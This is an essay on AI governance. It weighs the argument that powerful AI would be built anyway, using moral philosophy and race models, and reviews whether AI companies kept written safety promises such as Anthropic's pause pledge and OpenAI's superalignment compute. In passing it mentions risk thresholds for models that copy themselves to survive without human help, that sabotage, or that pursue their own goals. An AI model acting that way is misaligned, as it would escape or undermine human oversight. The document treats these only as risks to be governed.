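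If the company takes the resources for extra safety work from those that serve customers, it reaches each level of capability on the same date as before. With a cap on how much service customers can lose, and most of the extra safety work done early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the starting chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the 51% by less than another percentage point, though slowing that research helps more when the cap is looser.

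These results resemble the case where c stays at 0.5, because the regulator decides how the company uses its computing power. They do not predict what a company would do if it could use its safety gains to progress faster. The 75% is also an assumption from a scenario, so the size of the fall is more informative than either figure alone.

Such a rule would be harder to design if safety work also advanced capability. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability. In that case the regulator can't tell in advance how much it will lose. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research. It would have to specify, for instance, whether a company could count RLHF work towards its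 safety share.

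## The argument that AI would be built anyway

Many people who fear advanced AI nevertheless build it, or work for or fund the companies that do. They usually defend this with an argument:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whoever abstains.
2. The outcome will be better if a careful developer is among the leaders.
3. Careful people should therefore build it, or help a careful developer to do so.

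The conclusion also assumes, though supporters often don't say so, that a careful developer who joins the race won't make it so much faster or more dangerous that the harm outweighs the benefit of its care. The argument is also vague about timing. It is fairly easy to believe that somebody will build powerful AI within fifty years, but a company that wants to show its own work changes nothing has to establish that AI would have arrived at about the same time without it.

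The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, needs work, and a weapons laboratory offers him a job. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it and the research will go faster. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning gave too little weight to George's own convictions.

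### Three versions of the argument

Anthropic calls its version of this argument the "race to the top". Amodei hopes that if the company succeeds commercially while following strict safety rules, its rivals will feel pressure to adopt similar ones. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. However, the British government had also asked leading companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Rivals are unlikely to copy a failing company, so the theory gives Anthropic a safety reason to do most of what it would do for profit. This makes the theory hard to test by watching Anthropic.

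In a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, compared AI development to a race through a minefield. Each player wants to be ahead, but one player's mistake could kill everyone. A cautious player with a lead could study alignment, warn the others about dangers, share safety methods and use its own AI systems to defend against dangerous ones. This is a reason to work inside a careful company, where staff can study the newest models and influence how the company uses its lead. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

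Jaan Tallinn says his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He says prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so his refusal to invest would not stop them. He also gives away more when he is richer, and thinks his donations are needed most if AI advances quickly, which is when his shares are likely to be worth most.

### Acts that make no difference on their own

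In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

Glover thought people often underestimate the effects of their actions. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes for an ethics course, explains what he called a "size illusion". A donor knows her gift won't end a famine and wrongly concludes that it won't make a significant difference to anyone. An engineer could make the same mistake about AI. If her work brings powerful AI forward by one day, it barely changes the history of technology, but everyone on Earth has one less day to prepare.

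In another of Glover's examples, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred baked beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, yet they all go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit does as much harm as if he had stolen one villager's whole lunch. The example fits thousands of engineers who each make AI slightly more capable, but not a company whose rivals would have done all of its work anyway.

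Derek Parfit discussed that kind of case in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither could have saved him by not shooting. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. Petersson (2004) observes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit relied mainly on intuitions about cases like this one.

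Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now argued that a person should choose the act with the best expected effects, given what other people will probably do. Each person may then act rightly even though the group does worse than it could have. He compared this to strength, since people who are each weak may be strong together.

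On either view, the fact that one person's withdrawal would change nothing doesn't mean that a group's withdrawal would change nothing. Under Parfit's later view, it is easier to excuse someone who builds AI because others will, but only if that person can't influence the others. The head of an AI company can offer rival companies a deal or ask a government to restrain them all. Glover also pointed out that effects can spiral, as when a political party loses voters, looks hopeless and so loses more. Similarly, a famous researcher who joins a company may attract others, and one who resigns may prompt many others to leave. The best-known people in the field therefore have the least reason to assume that their choices make no difference.

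### An example with five companies

Suppose five companies can build powerful AI and nobody else could do it for twelve years. Working alone, company A would take 5 years, B 5.1, C 5.2, D 5.5 and E 6.

| Companies that withdraw | Years until the first system | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | None |
| Only A | 5.1 | About five weeks |
| Only B, C, D or E | 5 | None |
| A, B and C | 5.5 | Six months |
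| All five | 12 | Seven years |

The delays from each company withdrawing alone add up to five weeks, but if all five withdraw together, the delay is seven years. Each chief executive can truthfully tell her staff that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing, even though the five companies together could have prevented what happened.

Each company could promise to stop if the other four do. A company would risk little by signing, because the promise would bind nobody if one of the others refused. Once all five had signed, they would need inspectors to check for cheating.

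Now suppose that a sixth company, in a country that won't sign the agreement, could build the system in 6.5 years. The joint withdrawal would then delay the system by eighteen months instead of seven years. The main effect of a foreign competitor on the argument is to reduce what an agreement can achieve, though it does so less the further behind the competitor is. The example also leaves out some side effects. If A withdrew, its engineers and chips might go to B, which would shorten the delay. The remaining companies might also feel less pressure to hurry, which would lengthen it.

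Suppose E is the careful company. If it withdraws alone, it gives up any influence over the others without delaying the first system, so it has a good reason to stay. But E is last, and its care won't make the first system safer unless the leaders copy it. To build the first system itself, E would have to finish in less than five years, which would bring the danger forward for everybody. E's founders would have to show that the benefit of its care outweighs the lost time.

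### Technologies that people have restrained

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) disputed the idea that valuable technologies are inevitable. She listed some that people had held back over worries about safety or ethics, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, agreed to a moratorium and then to guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. The American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year.

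Progress can also be slow when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think.

Grace's cases show that societies often delay useful technologies, sometimes by decades. They are weaker evidence that rivals would give up a technology that promised enormous profits and military power. A country loses very little by banning human cloning. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, but the record is mixed. Most countries gave them up, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran a very large programme. Grace also wonders whether such weapons were just not useful.

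The usual argument against stopping AI development is that someone less careful will continue it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. That number overstates how many serious competitors there are, because few organisations can afford enough chips to train the most capable models. But the Trump administration and other opponents of regulation argue that limits would let competitors get ahead.

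Grace answered with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster, in which both players lose 10 units and neither takes anything from the other. The table gives your average result.

| | The other player builds | The other player refrains |
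|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You refrain | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by doing whatever the other does. If both refrain from building AI, neither has a reason to start, so a player who can convince the other that she will refrain may be able to end the race.

The best choice depends on the chance of disaster, p. If the other player refrains, a player gets an average payoff of 9 − 20p by building and 0 by refraining, so building is better when p is below 45%. If the other player builds, the payoffs are −1 − 10p for building and −10 for refraining, so building is better when p is below 90%. Below 45%, each player therefore does best by building whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both players end up worse off than if they had both refrained. Above 90%, neither should build. Whatever the value of p, both players would prefer nobody building to both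 building, so even someone who thinks a race is unavoidable has a reason to want an enforceable agreement.

The payoffs are made up, as Grace says, but the game helps explain why people who agree about the competition disagree about what to do. An official who puts the chance of disaster at 2% sees an ordinary arms race, while a campaigner who puts it at 95% sees no reason to want to win. Cooperation between America and China therefore depends partly on whether their leaders come to similar views of the danger.

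The argument also depends on whether each country can check what the other is doing. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down and expect the Americans to agree. A sceptic would reply that either country could sign an agreement and keep developing AI in secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy, which may make this problem worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too. They think people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing isn't in a country's own interest once it counts the risks.

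Grace also questions whether a careful developer needs to be ahead. In one of her calculations, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half of the careful developer's safety work also makes the rival's system safer. The careful developer does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though this guarantees that it loses the race. The result would change if the rival ignored the research, but it shows that careful developers can sometimes do more good by making a rival's AI safer than by trying to build AI first.

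### Whether safety-minded founders sped up the race

In 2025, Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers, argued that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists". He deliberately argued only one side and took much of his evidence from Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

His best evidence concerns the years before Anthropic existed. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. When Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand advanced chips, Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3. A few dozen chips counted as large-scale at the time, and some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. According to Hao, he argued that because larger models might be dangerous, OpenAI should build them as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have time to make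 them safe before anyone else caught up.

In January 2020 Amodei and his colleagues, including three other future founders of Anthropic, published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how a language model improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Ellen objects that the paper showed competitors how to go faster. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 that June, apparently against Amodei's wishes. GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Meta pressed their managers to do the same.

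Ellen rejects the defence that others would soon have done the same work. He says that Google's leaders did not commit to very large language models until ChatGPT frightened them in late 2022, and that Chinese companies began funding such models seriously only after that. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

He also argues that Anthropic repeated the pattern. The company held back its first Claude model in 2022, but by April 2023 it was telling investors it planned to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times more capable than any then available. In 2023 it introduced a version of Claude that could read about 75,000 words at once, far more than ChatGPT could. In 2024 it released the first AI agent that could operate a computer's browser. Ellen accepts that none of these was a major advance on what rivals could do, and that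 Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI.

Ellen makes a good case that Amodei accelerated OpenAI's work, because Ellen can point to particular decisions that colleagues opposed. But his claim that no other company was prepared to train language models at this scale is too strong. Google published T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on web text, in October 2019, and Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model in February 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so OpenAI was well ahead, but its rivals were already moving in the same direction. Ellen also concedes that OpenAI researchers and executives outside the safety community were important to the project. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman both wanted a big model, and they might have pushed for one without Amodei.

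An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied in the comments that many of the factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, but said they did not have time for a detailed rebuttal. The employee also said they had written down which actions by Anthropic would be grounds for them to resign.

Another commenter objected that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on it, people who don't worry will do the work. The commenter thought this mattered far more than the small delay the refusals would cause. This is the same argument as in Williams's story of George. It is plausible for senior staff who decide what to build and when to release it, but less so for a junior engineer who follows instructions, since the company will build much the same thing whatever the engineer thinks.

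Tallinn wrote that Anthropic's founders could have raised as much money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He believes they chose investors like him to keep venture capitalists' desire for profit from shaping their early strategy. He acknowledged that his name may have helped them recruit staff, and said he had hesitated because investing would signal approval. If he is right about the money, his investment did little to speed Anthropic up, and any harm it did came mainly from the endorsement.

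Tallinn accepted one criticism, which resembles Parfit's point about groups. Some decision theorists hold that a person should choose as if choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Tallinn observed that his policy was similar to those of Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, so his choice was perhaps not purely individual. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had declined to invest in Anthropic, replied that people probably reason too differently for the theory to apply. Dai had declined because he didn't want to endorse Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in the company's favour.

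### How the number of competitors affects the risk

Ellen's argument is mostly about speed, but a new company can also make a race more dangerous by leaving its rivals with less room for caution. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this effect in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends their model.

Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's level of safety then sets the chance of disaster for everyone, which is 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much it hates to lose.

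If the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, where s is the leader's safety level. It then gains about s − d on average, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The runner-up will therefore cut its safety to win whenever s is greater than d/e. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its own safety level to d/e, up to the maximum of 1, so a small lead forces it to take large risks.

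With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is:

| Number of teams | Losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) | Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |

The percentages are high because, in the model, a team with no safety measures is certain to cause a disaster. The comparison between rows is more useful. Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous, even though the newcomers are no more reckless than the others. Reducing e, for instance by persuading the teams to share the profits, makes it safer.

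In this model, founding another company is harder to defend than joining an existing one. Joining the leader may widen its lead and give it more room for safety, while strengthening the runner-up may reduce both. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI, which was ahead, and started a competitor. They could reply that OpenAI would not have used its lead for safety, and that the model leaves out the possibility of one company persuading others to copy its precautions, which the race to the top requires.

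In later models, too, competitors add to the danger. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a larger group of teams is more likely to include at least one that ignores safety, and that team then wins. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that adding companies makes every company race harder, provided that the number of companies doesn't itself change the danger when they all devote the same share of their resources to research. In his illustrative scenario, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule on how much they put into research would stretch it to 69 months.

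### Telling a true claim of inevitability from a convenient one

The claim that someone else would build AI anyway may be true even when the speaker profits from saying it. Outsiders can check how specific the claim is. People who know what Google was planning can challenge "If we hadn't trained this model, Google would have trained one like it within a year", but "AI is coming whatever we do" is much harder to refute.

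People usually want a careful developer to be ahead because it could use its lead to work on safety. They can test this argument by looking at what a company does when it gets ahead. OpenAI had a large lead with GPT-3 and was selling access to it within weeks of publishing the details. A company that says it needs a lead should explain in advance how large a lead would be enough and what it would then do more slowly.

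Support for an agreement is more revealing still, because a company that races only because its rivals do should want a way to stop them all. Anthropic gave competition as a reason when it weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, so it ought to welcome rules that would also hold its competitors back. The leading American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but this is poor evidence that they want such rules. Gan points out that the accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

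A stronger sign that a company wants to slow down would be a public offer to do so on stated terms if named rivals did the same and let inspectors check. Company lawyers might object that American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. The company could then publicly ask Congress for an exemption, or for a law that binds all of them.

Outsiders should also check whether a company is consistent in claiming that AI would be built anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, which make sense only if a shortage of chips can delay AI development. If the limits work, American companies have more time before a Chinese rival catches up, and less reason to say they can't slow down.

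## Whether written safety promises have held

Companies usually cite their rivals to explain their speed, and in February 2026 Anthropic cited them to explain why it had weakened a promise to stop. Such promises are a good test of whether governance research affects what companies do, because many of them appear in safety frameworks, which researchers helped to design. The research restrains companies if they keep these promises even when doing so becomes difficult, but much less if they keep the easy ones and rewrite the others before they apply.

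### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 would cover models that substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or showed early signs of an ability to copy themselves and survive without human help. Each level had its own safeguards against theft and misuse.

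In that first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not comply with the safeguards for their level. It expected the ASL-3 rules to be "difficult, binding constraints". In a footnote, it ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, describes the policy as one it was "unilaterally adopting" and the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable part.

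Anthropic's safety promise always had an exception, which the company widened in 2024. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was merely about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

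Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

| Situation | Promise in 2023 | Promise in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't make a dangerous model safe enough | Pause scaling or delay release | Publish its assessment of the risk and its reasons for going ahead |
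| Rivals' models are just as dangerous | Same promise; rivals are no excuse | May use this as a reason to go ahead; if it is a major one, the board and an outside trust must approve |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | Same promise | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has the lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Same promise | Delay until it matches them |

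As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if its rivals raise theirs or if it is well ahead. Anthropic did not remove any protection already in place, but it now only recommends that the industry protect against theft by hostile states, which its old policy would have required it to do at a later level.

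Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The board approved the change unanimously. Anthropic (2026) explained the change more fully in a post that day. It had found its danger thresholds much harder to apply than it expected, because a model could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge without anyone being able to show that it would help a terrorist. Governments had not acted as Anthropic had hoped, and no company could meet the hardest requirements alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because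 doing so could force the company to stop.

These are serious difficulties, but none had yet forced Anthropic to choose between keeping its promise and keeping up with its competitors. In the new policy, Anthropic describes a world where careful companies pause and careless ones carry on, but concedes that this "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would eventually put the company too far behind.

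Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She thought Anthropic had used its reputation for safety to sell itself and dropped it when it stopped being useful. That view is hard to reconcile with the company's refusal, in the same week, to lift two restrictions on military use of its models, which lost it a Pentagon contract. The Center for AI Safety attributed the change to competition and profit. It argued that each loosened promise speeds up AI development, which gives every company a reason to loosen the next one. It also argued that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind no longer had robust commitments against releasing models they judged highly dangerous.

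Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They still believe it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Their defence of the new policy counts against the old one, because many people took the promise at face value and, as Williams and Freund say, Anthropic did not correct them. They also argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

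### Promises that Anthropic kept

Anthropic had promised in a written policy to introduce stronger safeguards before releasing a model that crossed its ASL-3 threshold for dangerous capabilities, and it did so in May 2025. It wasn't sure that its new model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. The safeguards included programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Such filters are expensive to build and sometimes block innocent customers. Anthropic says it developed them because of the policy, and that some other companies have since adopted similar ones. If so, a policy that began with governance researchers changed products at more than one company.

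The company also made this promise a little easier to keep. Eight days before it announced the safeguards, it amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic (2026) calls this change minor in its public log of revisions. The change affected protection against model theft but not the filters that users met.

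A second promise is easier for outsiders to check. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by each clearly more capable model that followed. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. It also said the model had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research, though it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence. Reaching that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and removed the requirement. Anthropic could reply that it had just published much of the same analysis voluntarily, but it raised the threshold when its models were getting close to it.

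Anthropic missed other commitments. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It later named some of the capabilities that would require stronger protection, but nine months after introducing its ASL-3 safeguards it admitted that the higher levels were still largely undefined. A review in October 2024 found smaller lapses, which the company reported itself. For example, one set of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic responded partly by allowing six months between tests instead of three.

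Under the new policy, Anthropic also publishes safety goals and reports on its progress towards them, though it doesn't treat them as firm commitments. By April 2026 it had met two, including a goal to launch ambitious research projects on security, which it could meet even if none of the projects succeeded. Not every revision has weakened the policy. Anthropic has since replaced the security research goal with more detailed ones, and it has also given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

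### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over four years. Unlike a promise to pause, this commitment applied immediately and specified an amount.

OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the pledge would become a smaller share of the total as the company's supply grew. If OpenAI had 100 chips at the time and doubled its supply every year, the 20 chips it pledged would be only 2.5% of the total after three years. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the computing power over the four years, so it could give the team very little at the start without anyone being able to prove that it had broken its promise.

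OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised share of computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Sam Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

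Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. OpenAI has never published figures that would settle the matter. But Leike's public complaint supports the reports, and OpenAI could easily have answered them if it had kept its promise. This is stronger evidence of decoupling than anything in Anthropic's record, because OpenAI publicly announced a resource that, by these accounts, the intended recipients did not receive.

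### Promises that depend on rivals

Other companies have also made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

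Google DeepMind made a similar change that year with fewer conditions. The third version of its framework allows the company, when deciding whether to release a model, to consider how much danger the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared that version with the second and found that this clause was new. The company also became vaguer about when a model would count as dangerous. It had defined one threshold partly by whether AI could substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024, but it deleted the figure and the dates. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

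Meta's framework sets its threshold at a model that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. If a rival has already released a model that can do the same thing, Meta's model may not meet the threshold.

The case for such clauses is reasonable. If a dangerous capability is already available to everybody, one company gains little safety by withholding it and may lose customers to a less careful firm. But small increases can add up. If each company releases a model only when it raises the existing danger by no more than 10%, ten releases could still raise the danger to about 2.6 times its original level. Every company would have kept its promise and could cite the others' releases to justify its own. An absolute limit, such as the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy, would stop the increase at some point.

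xAI's revisions are harder to defend. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. Between the two versions xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and where it had promised to notify the police immediately of certain dangers, it now wrote that it "may" do so. A draft isn't a promise, and the company might have found that its thresholds measured the wrong thing. It didn't explain the changes, so outsiders have no way to tell.

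### Studies of many companies

Stelling and her colleagues, who worked at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They first published the results in December 2025 and have since revised them. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these areas. Its average of 34% was the highest, followed by OpenAI's 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, with 8%.

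Low scores are unsurprising when a young industry is measured against nuclear power. It is more revealing that a company could score 54% by copying the best answer any of the twelve companies gave to each criterion. The others therefore can't say that most of these commitments are impractical, although a small company may have promised more because it is less likely to build a dangerous model. Most of the frameworks were vague about pausing and left the final decision to executives. None of the companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

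These scores rate companies' written promises, not whether they kept them. xAI earned credit for promising to publish test results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual safety document and published one only the following month. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so its 34% score doesn't reflect the later removal of the promise to pause. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

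The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. A panel of experts grades each company using public information and the company's answers to a survey. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and 35 indicators, ranging from safety research to whistleblower protection.

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Governance part of that score | Future of Life Institute grade, December 2025 |
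|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D |

Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's, but the institute, which also considered what the companies did, gave Meta the lower grade. It gave no company more than a D for its plans to control AI systems at least as capable as people. The institute is a strict judge because it campaigns against building superintelligence, but it ranks the leading companies in much the same order as other assessments do.

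In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and reporting. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoresheet to check for public evidence that each company had kept eight of these commitments. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On protecting models from theft, the average was only 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Some of those eleven probably had defences that they sensibly kept secret. But the public couldn't know this, and companies have little reason to keep a promise that nobody outside can check.

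At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI agreed to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by the time of Stelling and colleagues' study, which lists six signatories that had not, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. However, the companies set their own thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues scored every framework below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, which makes the promise hard to break.

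Others have accused signatories of breaking the Seoul commitments on openness. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took several weeks to publish a safety report on it. That August, sixty British parliamentarians called the delay a breach of trust. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, which is difficult to disprove because the Seoul wording was loose.

### The White House accord

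The latest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it morally binding.

The signatories' frameworks were weak in these areas. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia a score of zero for internal audits. Anthropic had no board committee devoted to risk. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI barely mentioned outside audits. Companies that honoured the accord would therefore have to do some things they had not previously promised. Outsiders could check the simplest of these by asking each company to name its auditor and its committee, but they would learn less about whether the auditor was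 competent. Anthropic already has an outside firm check about once a year whether it followed the procedures in its policy, but the firm does not check whether the results were safe.

### Why companies weaken their promises

A company that weakens a safety promise may never have intended it to govern decisions, in which case the promise was decoupled from practice from the start. Or the company may have meant it and later found that competition had made it too hard to keep. The company might publish the same revision and explanation in either case, so the evidence has to come from how it behaved before the revision.

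If a promise was decoupled from practice from the start, it should have had little effect even when it was easy to keep. Staff would have made no plans to carry it out, and managers would have ignored it in small matters as well as large ones. Internal emails or testimony from former employees could show this. Leike's account of his team's struggle for chips is evidence of this kind. If the promise was sincere, the company should have made some sacrifice to keep it before weakening it. The company should also weaken it only as far as competition requires, and want laws that would let it make the promise again.

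Anthropic's record mostly supports the second explanation. It built its ASL-3 safeguards when it could have argued that its model hadn't crossed the threshold, and it reported that a test was three days late, which a company that didn't take its policy seriously would probably not have noticed. It has also promised to delay if its rivals adopt strong safeguards. But the widened exception of 2024 suggests that its leaders doubted they should pause alone well before they said so prominently, and its mixed record on legislation also counts against it. The most likely account is that the policy governed decisions that required moderate sacrifices, and that some or all of the people who wrote it never expected it to hold when the sacrifice was very large.

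Having to revise a safety promise publicly restrains a company. If Anthropic's policy had been only for show, the company could have left the promise in place and ignored it. By rewriting it, Anthropic invited bad headlines, lost the trust of some supporters and gave the MisAnthropic signatories one of their main complaints. It presumably accepted this because staff and outsiders would have noticed a breach. This restraint is weaker when a company revises its policy without explanation, as Google DeepMind and xAI did, because someone has to compare the versions line by line to find what was removed.

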